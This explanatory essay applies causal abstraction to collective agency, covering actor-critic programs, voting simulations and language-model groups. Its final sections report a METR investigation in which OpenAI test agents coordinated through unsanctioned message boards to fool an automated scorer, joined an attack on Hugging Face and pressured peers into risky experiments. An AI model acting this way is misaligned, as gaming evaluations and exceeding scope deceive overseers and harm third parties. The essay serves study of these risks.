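A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others. You intervene by replacing a rule and working out what follows. A simpler model is a *causal abstraction* of a detailed one if both give the same answers, with or without interventions.

The hard part is predicting the effects of interventions. Suppose a bakery sells trays of bread for £20 and trays of cakes for £40, and always bakes equal numbers of each. A simple model that counts only trays predicts its takings perfectly, at £30 a tray. If the owner then bakes eight trays of bread and two of cakes, the model predicts £300, but the bakery takes £240. The number of trays summarised past takings well, but it isn't a causal abstraction, because it doesn't predict takings when the owner changes the mix.

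Comparing the models takes two translations. One, $\tau$, turns states of the detailed model into states of the simple one, such as 200 citizens' votes into a country's decision. The other, $\omega$, does the same for interventions. For every intervention $i$ that has a translation, the models must satisfy

$$\tau(\text{result of } i \text{ in the detailed model})=\text{result of }\omega(i)\text{ in the simple model}.$$

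If the results involve chance, their probabilities must match in the two models. A *strong* abstraction also requires every intervention in the simple model to correspond to at least one in the detailed model.

The members' decision rules are variables in these models too. They can respond to changes in other variables, as the mouse's rule responded to the ice in the causal test for single agents.

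### Excluding empty goals

Jørgensen and colleagues usually count an agent as rational if it plays a *best response*, meaning it chooses the rule with the highest expected utility given everything else in the model.

Every rule is a best response under a constant utility function, so a *non-trivial* agent must also follow different rules in at least two contexts. This condition excludes a rock, but not every system with an empty goal. Suppose a clerk reprograms a ticket machine whenever the weather forecast changes. The machine follows different rules in different contexts, yet each rule is still a best response under a constant utility function. Anyone using the test should therefore also require a goal that makes some of the available rules worse than others.

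### The actor and the critic

Many learning programs have two parts. An *actor* chooses actions, and a *critic* predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the predicted reward for the action it takes. The critic's utility is highest when its prediction matches the reward that follows.

Suppose such a program chooses between two routes for a delivery, and its reward is 1 if the software records a tip and 0 if not. If $s_a$ is the chance of arriving on time by route $a$, and $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the chances of a recorded tip when the delivery is on time and late, the critic's best prediction is

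$$q(a)=s_a r_1+(1-s_a)r_0.$$

At first, the parcel has a 20% chance of arriving on time by the side streets and a 70% chance by the main road. The software records a tip for 90% of on-time deliveries and 10% of late ones.

| Conditions | Prediction for side streets | Prediction for main road | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.26 | 0.66 | Main road |
| Roadworks cut the main road to 10% on time | 0.26 | 0.18 | Side streets |
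| A software fault swaps the two tip rates | 0.74 | 0.34 | Side streets |

Neither part has the goal of earning tips. The critic gets a perfect score on a route that never earns a tip, as long as it predicts no tip, and the actor only follows the critic's predictions. But $q(a)$ equals the expected reward, so a single agent that maximised actual reward would make the same choice in every row. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-part model for any values of these probabilities.

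This settles a puzzle in earlier work. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had pointed out that one reasonable-looking diagram of the system shows only the critic as an agent. That diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, but in practice it tries to influence both. Kenton and colleagues replied that the correct diagram has two agents. They also drew a coarser diagram with a single agent but didn't show why it was legitimate, and the later proof does.

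The proof doesn't cover every intervention. If someone froze the critic's predictions at 0.26 and 0.66, the actor would stay on the main road throughout the roadworks. The one-agent model has no variable for the critic, so this change can't be translated into it and doesn't count against it. That seems acceptable, since damaging part of an animal can also stop it from pursuing its goals. But the pair then counts as one agent only for the interventions the modeller allows. The model also assumes that the critic has finished learning.

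### Why a shared goal is not enough

Members who want exactly the same thing can still fail the test. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two members each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. These are the same payoffs as in Gold and Sugden's game of "low" and "high".

If one member chooses 0, the other's best response is also 0, so the pair can settle on either 0 or 1. A single agent choosing for both would always pick 1. The detailed model therefore has two possible outcomes and the simple model has one, so the pair isn't a collective agent by the best-response standard. Someone who treated the pair as one agent would wrongly predict that it could never get stuck on 0.

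The pair passes if each member instead reasons as if moving first, choosing the number that would be best once the other had responded. Both then choose 1. So whether two people form a collective agent can depend on how they reason as well as what they want.

### Members whose rules never change

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out collective agency in some cases. Given a strong abstraction, a group is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

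1. Each member whose behaviour makes up the group's action keeps the same rule, whatever happens to the rules behind the other variables.
2. The translation keeps apart all the different situations that the group's action depends on. In mathematical terms, it is injective on them.

If no member changes its rule, the group's response to any given situation stays the same, so the group can't follow two different rules.

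The second condition prevents a false positive. Suppose a shop assistant always offers umbrellas on wet days and sunglasses on dry ones. The shop might then offer umbrellas on 20% of days in a dry climate and 80% in a wet one. If the simple model doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones, the shop will seem to have changed its policy to suit the climate, even though the assistant followed the same rule in both.

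Surprisingly, this result may exclude insect colonies. If honeybee scouts follow fixed rules for dancing and for stopping other dancers, their swarm isn't a non-trivial agent, however reliably it picks the best box. Picking a better box only applies the same rules to a new situation. If large cavities suddenly became deadly, scouts with fixed rules would keep choosing them. Such a swarm would be like the thermostat, which is an agent in Kenton's sense only together with the process that created it.

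Even members that change their rules may not form an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues list as future work a theory of when collective agency emerges.

### Five countries and their pollution

To measure how closely a group approximates one agent, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, with between 99 and 412 in each. Every country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has the utility

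$$U=a\,q-b\,q^2-d\,Q^2,$$

where $q$ is their own country's pollution and $Q$ is the world's total. The citizen gains from the activities that pollute, but each extra unit brings less, and the world total does harm. The researchers then lowered individual citizens' values of $a$, as a tax or a campaign might, and computed where the votes would settle. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

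In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form and its own parameters $A$, $B$ and $D$. Setting the slope of that function to zero gives its best choice:

$$q=\frac{A}{2B}-\frac{D}{B}\,Q.$$

For two of the voting rules, the team estimated $D/B$ from how a country reacted when only foreigners' preferences changed. They trained a neural network on 1,000 random sets of changes to translate the changes in all 1,000 citizens into a value of $A/B$ for each country. The table gives the error summed over the five countries and averaged over 500 new sets. The baseline always predicts the pollution from before the changes, averaged over many draws for the random dictator.

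| Voting rule | Baseline | Country model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9% |

Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their utility functions and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens make it best for each to report honestly. The sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as each citizen's function, so the country is exactly one agent, with Harsanyi's weighted sum as its goal. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from fitting the model.

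Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. The single-agent model is not guaranteed to work here, but it still predicts well. This may be partly because the simulated citizens all came from the same narrow ranges. In a polarised country where 51 people want 8 units and 49 want 2, two people changing sides would move the result from 8 to 2.

The third rule picks one citizen in each country by lottery and uses that citizen's utility function as the country's. (A linear pool works in much the same way.) Suppose one of a country's two citizens wants 2 units and the other wants 8, and a tax lowers both figures by one. The lottery now gives 1 or 7. Predicting the new average of 4 gives an average error of 3, and so does predicting the old average of 5. Knowing about the tax doesn't help, because nearly all the uncertainty is about who wins the lottery. The network did slightly worse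 than the baseline even though the team gave it the average of the citizens' own parameters instead of an estimated $D/B$.

The low errors for the first two rules are weaker evidence of agency than they look, because the network can assign a country a new goal after every change. Suppose $D/B$ is 0.1 and the world total is 20. The model fits a country that pollutes 3 units if $A/2B=5$, and one that pollutes 7 units if $A/2B=9$. Any set of pollution levels fits some set of goals, so a low error shows mainly that pollution is predictable from the citizens' preferences. It would also be predictable from them if every country adopted twice its median vote.

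A stricter test would require each country's goal to depend only on its own citizens. The model would then have to predict how a country with a fixed goal reacts to changes abroad. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting would pass, since the country's $A$ is the sum of its own citizens' values, but median voting might not. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism.

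### Coin flips with and without intent

In the toy model from the review under Jan Kulveit's post, a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes it better than every alternative. The test applies to a single choice and doesn't cover how that choice would change under different conditions.

The two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. The first wins if the results match. If she believes that the second will show tails when she picks heads and heads when she picks tails, she expects either fixed choice to lose every time and a flip to win half the time, so flipping is her single best choice. The second player, who wins if the results differ, can have similar beliefs about the first, in which case both flips show intent.

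If we treat the pair as one agent, it has no opponent to outguess it. Any joint choice that includes a flip is then worth only an average of choices that don't, so only four of the pair's nine joint choices, those without a flip, can show intent.

This verdict changes if a third player can anticipate the pair's joint choice and wins by guessing the result. The guess is always right if neither player flips a coin, right half the time if one does, and right a quarter of the time if both do. Flipping both coins is now the pair's single best choice, so the same behaviour shows collective intent.

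### Choosing the translation

Someone has to choose the high-level variables and how to translate the members' states into them. Jørgensen and colleagues place hardly any restrictions on how interventions translate, and argue that further limits should come from the context. Their models also rely on a distinction between ordinary variables and the mechanisms behind them. MacDermott and colleagues criticised Kenton's work for leaving that distinction undefined.

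The test can become worthless if the translation is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they used language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". An untrained model can't do this, but their translation matched its internal states to an algorithm that can, and the match was 100% accurate under interventions.

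Restricting the translation to linear functions avoids that result, but false matches can still occur. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear translations can link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for, and that more flexible translations make such matches more likely. These results concern neural networks, but the voting simulation also used a flexible network as its translation.

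One safeguard is to try the same kind of translation on a group that shouldn't count as an agent, such as strangers in different cities who never interact. If it fits the strangers equally well, the fit is little evidence that the original group behaves as one agent. Reporting how complicated the translation must be also helps. Sutter and colleagues found that the translation needed for a perfect match became less complex as a language model was trained.

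There is also no agreed limit on error. The definition requires an exact match, but the simulation measured average error over one chosen range of changes. Jørgensen and colleagues think the right measure depends on the application. The improvement scores also depend on that range. If the changes in preferences had been tiny, the baseline would have been almost right, and even a good country model could have improved on it only slightly.

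### When a designer supplied the reward

Somebody chose the delivery program's goal of maximising recorded tips, even though it is neither the actor's goal nor the critic's. Kenton and colleagues remark that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The goal might therefore still be the designer's.

We can test whether the program's choices depend on the designer's wishes or on recorded tips by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Suppose the designer wants punctual deliveries and uses tips to measure them. If a software fault swaps the tip rates, the program switches to the slower route, even though the designer still wants punctual deliveries. If the designer instead starts to care only about saving fuel but leaves the software alone, the program's choices don't change. In both cases, we can predict the program's choices from the recorded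 tips but not from the designer's wishes.

By the predictive test, the goal belongs to the program. But the program would keep running without tips, so by the self-maintenance account its goal is still one set by the designer. If the designer changed the reward to count fuel instead of tips and retrained both parts, the pair would pursue the new goal.

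## Judging groups of AI systems

Before asking whether a group of language models has a goal, we have to decide what its members are. A delivery program with an actor and a critic has two parts because its designer built two. The members of a group of language models are harder to count because a developer can run one trained network in thousands of conversations at once, all with the same *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts).

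### What counts as one AI system

Jan Kulveit compares this problem to counting trees in *The Pando Problem* (2025). Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that share one root system. Felling one trunk leaves the others standing, so each trunk is an individual in one sense and the whole grove is in another. For AI, Kulveit lists several candidates:

- *One conversation*, whose character depends on the text so far and may not outlast it.
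- *One set of weights*, together with every conversation that runs on it.
- *A model family*, whose versions keep a name and a fairly consistent character through updates.
- *A character.* One set of weights can support several characters, and further training could probably recreate a character on different weights.
- *All of them.* Systems from different developers learn from similar data in similar ways, so it may sometimes help to treat them as one loosely coordinated whole.

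A reader's comment on *The Pando Problem* adds the case of programs that pass work between several models, which don't have to share weights or a character. Lawyers face the same difficulty when they ask which AI caused a harm. *How to Count AIs* notes that even a "single" agent today is often made up of instances of several models.

We can tell some of these candidates apart by disturbing them, as Doubrovinski proposed for exact copies. Suppose a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model to negotiate. If the buyer lowers her limit to £80, only her copy changes its offers. If the developer retrains the model and both people switch to the new version, both copies change. We should treat the copies as two agents with different instructions when predicting the price they agree on, but look at their shared weights to predict whether both will make the same arithmetic mistake.

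Kulveit thinks picturing AI systems as human individuals leads to two opposite mistakes. People expect a system's goals within one conversation to be more stable than they are, and they overlook how easily similar systems might cooperate. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make the hands fight. A real fight is hard to produce because whatever controls each hand knows too much about the other. Two copies of a model might likewise coordinate without exchanging messages, if each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. That would matter to anyone who uses one copy to check another's work. But Kulveit offers this as an intuition, and the negotiating copies show that models with identical weights can still behave differently when given different instructions.

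On public platforms, even the number of participants can be uncertain. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that the apparent participants in one discussion between AI agents could be a single agent, its subagents or people pretending to be agents.

### New capabilities and new goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between new capabilities and new goals, both of which can emerge when harmless systems combine. A team with a planner, a programmer and a reviewer might have the emergent capability to write software that none of them could write alone, while still aiming only at what the user requested. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also makes a claim about capability when it lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence.

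A group of pricing programs could have an emergent goal even if each program only maximises its own firm's profit. If one cuts its price and the others respond in ways that bring prices back up, the group has a goal by the disturbance test, although no program was aiming for high prices across the market. The goal would still depend entirely on the programs and their rules, much as the court's verdict depended on its judges' opinions.

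A group whose members have no separate aims may be closer to a single agent than to a society. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) require each member of a society to have an objective it could pursue even against the group. They say a planner, executor and reviewer that exist only to produce code don't form a society, so the whole system is the smallest unit that acts independently.

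In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, populations of language models developed strong collective biases although the individual models had none. The experiment used only two competing conventions and otherwise identical agents. To tell whether such a bias amounts to a goal, we would have to move some of the agents to the other convention and see whether the population returned to the first.

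### Guessing a number together

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether groups of language models have any structure beyond their separate members. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each gave a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and weren't told the size of the group. The only feedback after each round was whether the total was too high or too low.

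Suppose the target is 104. If all ten agents name 10, the total is 100, and if all ten name 11, it is 110. Agents that always react identically can never hit the target. One solution is for six to stay at 10 while four move to 11, but nobody can tell them who should move.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each also received a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

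The analysis looks for synergy, the information that several sources provide only in combination. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn}.$$

Redundant information is available from either source, and unique information from only one. Agents that always make the same guess can supply only redundant information. Identical copies can therefore produce synergy only if something, such as chance or a persona, makes them differ.

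Riedl's score for a whole group is

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

$V$ is the group's error, its total minus the target, and $X_k$ is agent $k$'s guess minus an equal share of the target. If the current error carries 0.5 bits about the next error and each of the ten guesses carries 0.03 bits about it, the score is 0.5 − 10 × 0.03 = 0.2. If the agents always made identical guesses, each guess would carry the full 0.5 bits, and the score would be 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = −4.5.

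Unconnected agents can also score above zero. Suppose ten agents' guesses drift independently, following normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.8 between one round and the next. The group's total then carries 0.74 bits about the next total, while the amounts carried by each guess alone add up to 0.48 bits, so the score is 0.26. The controls therefore matter more than the sign of the score. Riedl compared the real data with two kinds of shuffled data. One shuffle broke the link between agents and their guesses, and the other shifted guesses in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but disrupted its alignment with the others. Unconnected agents should score about the same after a time shift.

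Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05 on their own, and chance alone should produce about 5%. Yet when Riedl combined the p-values from all the groups, the result was below 10⁻¹⁶. Similarly, if 600 groups each had a p-value of 0.2, no group would stand out, but the combined p-value would also be below 10⁻¹⁶. The cause could be a weak effect in many groups, or a small flaw in the shuffled comparison that recurs in all of them. Riedl found the effect again with other baselines and ways of estimating information, which makes a flaw less likely. But the test still provides little evidence about any particular group.

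Synergy also differed from coordination. On a corrected version of the score, the evidence of synergy was strongest for groups that had only the rules (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest for groups told to think about others (p = 0.02). But when Riedl measured how well three agents' guesses jointly predicted the next group error, only the groups told to think about others scored above zero. In those groups, the third agent added almost nothing to the best pair's prediction. They seem to have coordinated mainly by aligning with the shared feedback, not through a more complex pattern.

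The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 showed similar signs of synergy, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept alternating between overshooting and undershooting the target.

These experiments used a single task, and Riedl supplied its goal. Riedl cautions that synergy can arise in simple systems and doesn't imply sophisticated thought. For example, the two switches at opposite ends of a staircase have 1 bit of synergy about the lamp they control, since neither switch's position alone shows whether the lamp is on. The switches have no goal, so a group needs to pass other tests before synergy counts as evidence of agency.

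### Voices inside one model

A single language model might already contain a group. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas claim that a "society of thought" debates inside every reasoning model, meaning a model that works through a problem in text before it answers. They cite *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, a study Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote.

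A text can contain several voices without coming from several agents, since one novelist can write both sides of an argument. As with Lee, Kondor and Ngo's subagents, suppressing a voice would be more informative than describing one. For example, suppressing the voice that raises objections should lead the model to make the errors that this voice used to catch.

Riedl and Rosas describe a similar test on attention heads, the components of a language model that combine information from different parts of a text. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that synergy between heads was concentrated in the middle layers of several models and absent from untrained ones. Removing the synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant heads did. This is good evidence that the heads depend on one another, but the experiment didn't test whether any head has a goal.

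### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents formed a large organisation that nobody had planned. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, and meant each to work alone. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

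Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, these agents shared the objective of getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They soon worked out the expected answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They spent days trying to get round this check, which OpenAI hadn't implemented. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about the scorer rather than to find answers.

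The agents divided up the work. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and agents that received assignments often delegated parts of them. They used markers such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, but they still duplicated work and sometimes conflicted. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would give the group information but risked their own tasks.

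The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more transcripts than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that the agents formed a social order, which he calls "the Board" to distinguish it from the message board they used. Nobody set it up deliberately, but it came to constrain the agents who had created it. It outlasted individual agents, it contained different roles, and agents treated its demands as reasons to act. For example, one agent promised to run a risky experiment and then asked for a delay. After another agent reminded it of its commitment, the first agent's reasoning ended with "We'll honor".

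Grinbaum places the Board somewhere between a statistical aggregate and a corporate agent. Unlike a court, it had a constantly changing membership, no unified procedure for reaching decisions, and no institution through which anyone could hold it responsible. He compares its autonomy to that of a queue or a market, which also constrain the people who make them up. The comparison is fair, but a queue doesn't pursue anything, so this kind of autonomy implies little about agency. Grinbaum also observes that journalists made the agents into a single protagonist by calling them a "swarm" or a "hive mind".

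### Testing the group for a goal of its own

The group's boundary was usable but not sharp. We could draw it around the 1,200 agents that used the board or the 700 that joined the attack, with or without the board itself. Including the board makes sense because it worked as the group's memory. Individual runs ended, but later agents could still read what earlier ones had written. However, agents also communicated through other channels, and new agents kept arriving. To find out how much the boundary helps with prediction, we would need to compare these agents with similar ones that never found the board, but METR's analysis covers only agents that used it.

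The evidence that the group had a persistent goal is mixed. It pursued several approaches to the scorer at once, and when one important agent handed over its research, a successor expanded the work. But around the start of 12 July, many runs ended together, including those of all the central coordinators METR had identified in the attack, and work on the attack then fell sharply. Ant colonies often recover from losing their foragers. We can't tell whether this group would have recovered, because the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

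Some of this persistence may come from the individual agents. New agents had the same kind of task and the same scorer, so the aim could have reappeared even without a board. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If training strengthened that habit, the trained weights would be a better explanation of why the agents sought one another out than anything about the group in July.

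METR's findings do not show that the group had a goal that no member had. Many members wanted to fool the scorer before they joined the common projects. An equally weighted sum of the members' goals can also explain the risky experiments, which look like stronger evidence because agents put the group's interests ahead of their own tasks. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment that would end its run would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. On average, the group would lose 0.02 passes and gain 1, so running the experiment would better serve the members' combined goals.

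The evidence would be stronger if the group had pursued something that reduced the total number of passes and that its members rejected when asked separately. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but most joined because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and took no part.

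The goal wasn't OpenAI's either, at least by the predictive test, because the agents pursued the score while OpenAI wanted to measure their skill. The goal would still count as borrowed on the view that artefacts only borrow their goals.

There is better evidence for an emergent capability. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar skill probably could not have reached. This makes sense for experiments that ended an agent's run, since only the other agents could use the results. METR says it would need more experiments to know how difficult the milestones were. The group also never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

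No one has tested whether we can predict the group's behaviour by treating it as one agent. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined the attack, which supports treating the group this way. However, similar models that read the same messages might respond alike without forming a collective agent. If the group were one agent trying to fool the scorer, we would expect it to search for information about the scorer. We would expect the same from many agents that were trying to pass and willing to help one another, along with duplicated work and recruiters who had to apply pressure.

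Researchers could compare the two descriptions in a sealed simulation with harmless tasks. Partway through, they could make some agents' unsolvable tasks solvable. If those agents cared only about their own scores, they should leave the common project and finish their tasks. A single agent that maximised the total number of passes would keep them on the project whenever their help gained the others more passes than they lost by staying. If the group behaved as this single agent would across many such changes, the one-agent model would predict it well, even if the group behaved that way because each member cared about the others.
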